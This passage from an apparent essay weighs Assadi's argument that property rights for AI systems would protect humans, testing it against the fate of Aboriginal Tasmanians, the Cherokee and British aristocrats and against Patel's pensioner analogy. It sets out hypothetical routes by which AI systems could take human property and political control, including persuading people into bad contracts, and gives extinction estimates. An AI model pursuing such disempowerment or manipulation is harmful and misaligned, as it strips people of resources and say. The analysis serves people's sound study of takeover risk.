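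Aboriginal Tasmanians had defended their land well enough to kill more than 200 colonists. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a long line across the settled part of the island to trap those who were still fighting, but the men caught only two people. The British eventually moved about 200 to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of respiratory disease. Fewer than 50 were still alive when the settlement closed in 1847. Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who had lived with seal hunters on other islands.

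If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanian case is worse for Assadi's argument than his own version of it. The Tasmanians could fight, bargain and keep a promise, but they still lost their land because nobody could make the British keep their promises. Assadi can fairly answer that the Tasmanians had never shared a legal system with the British, whereas AI systems would develop within one that humans had made. The Cherokee were an intermediate case. They had treaties and a favourable judgment from the highest court in the United States, but most white Americans did not regard them as fellow citizens.

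### Survival, property and political control

Humans could lose their property but survive, as the monks did, or keep both their lives and their property but have no say in how AI systems ran the world. Assadi's argument supports human survival better than it supports humans keeping their property or having a say. He argues that an AI that wanted resources would gain very little by killing people, because most of the matter they control isn't in their bodies. But people need food, and farming takes up more than a third of the world's land. Even if AI systems had property rights, Assadi guesses that the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad would be roughly 5% to 10%, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He thinks most of the remaining danger comes from one AI, or a closely coordinated group, that no longer needs anyone else.

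Besides fear, Assadi points to the incentives of AI companies. A company that had to pay its AI wages could recover the cost of training it only if the AI chose to hand some of the money back, so the company would have a reason to build an AI that wanted to share its wages. Filan objects that a company able to do this could presumably make the AI want whatever the company liked, and humans would then hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi agrees that this is true while the method works, but he expects the goals of AI systems to drift over many generations and wants property law to be in place by then.

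The case for secure property is weaker. Assadi himself thinks Jefferson's plan made economic sense, although it would have cost the Cherokee most of their land. AI systems could take property from humans in a similar way, through legal transfers, without declaring that human property no longer counted. They could raise taxes on idle land, or lend people money and accept their shares in payment. A much more capable AI might persuade people to sign bad contracts.

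Patel is more hopeful in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, which compares humans to American pensioners. By his estimate, about 20% of what a well-paid American earns goes to old people, most of them strangers. Workers pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, though they might leave if the rate were 99%. Patel thinks AI systems might support humans on similar terms, particularly if humans act while they still own the computers, factories and power stations that AI systems need. But pensioners can vote, and nothing in Assadi's argument implies that humans would have a vote that AIs owning most of the world's property would have to respect.

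A commenter on Patel's essay objects that groups that lose their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. In Britain, some aristocrats kept their property longer than their power. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, yet the Duke of Westminster's family still owns large parts of central London. Many other families had to sell their estates, partly to pay inheritance taxes that the House of Lords could no longer block.
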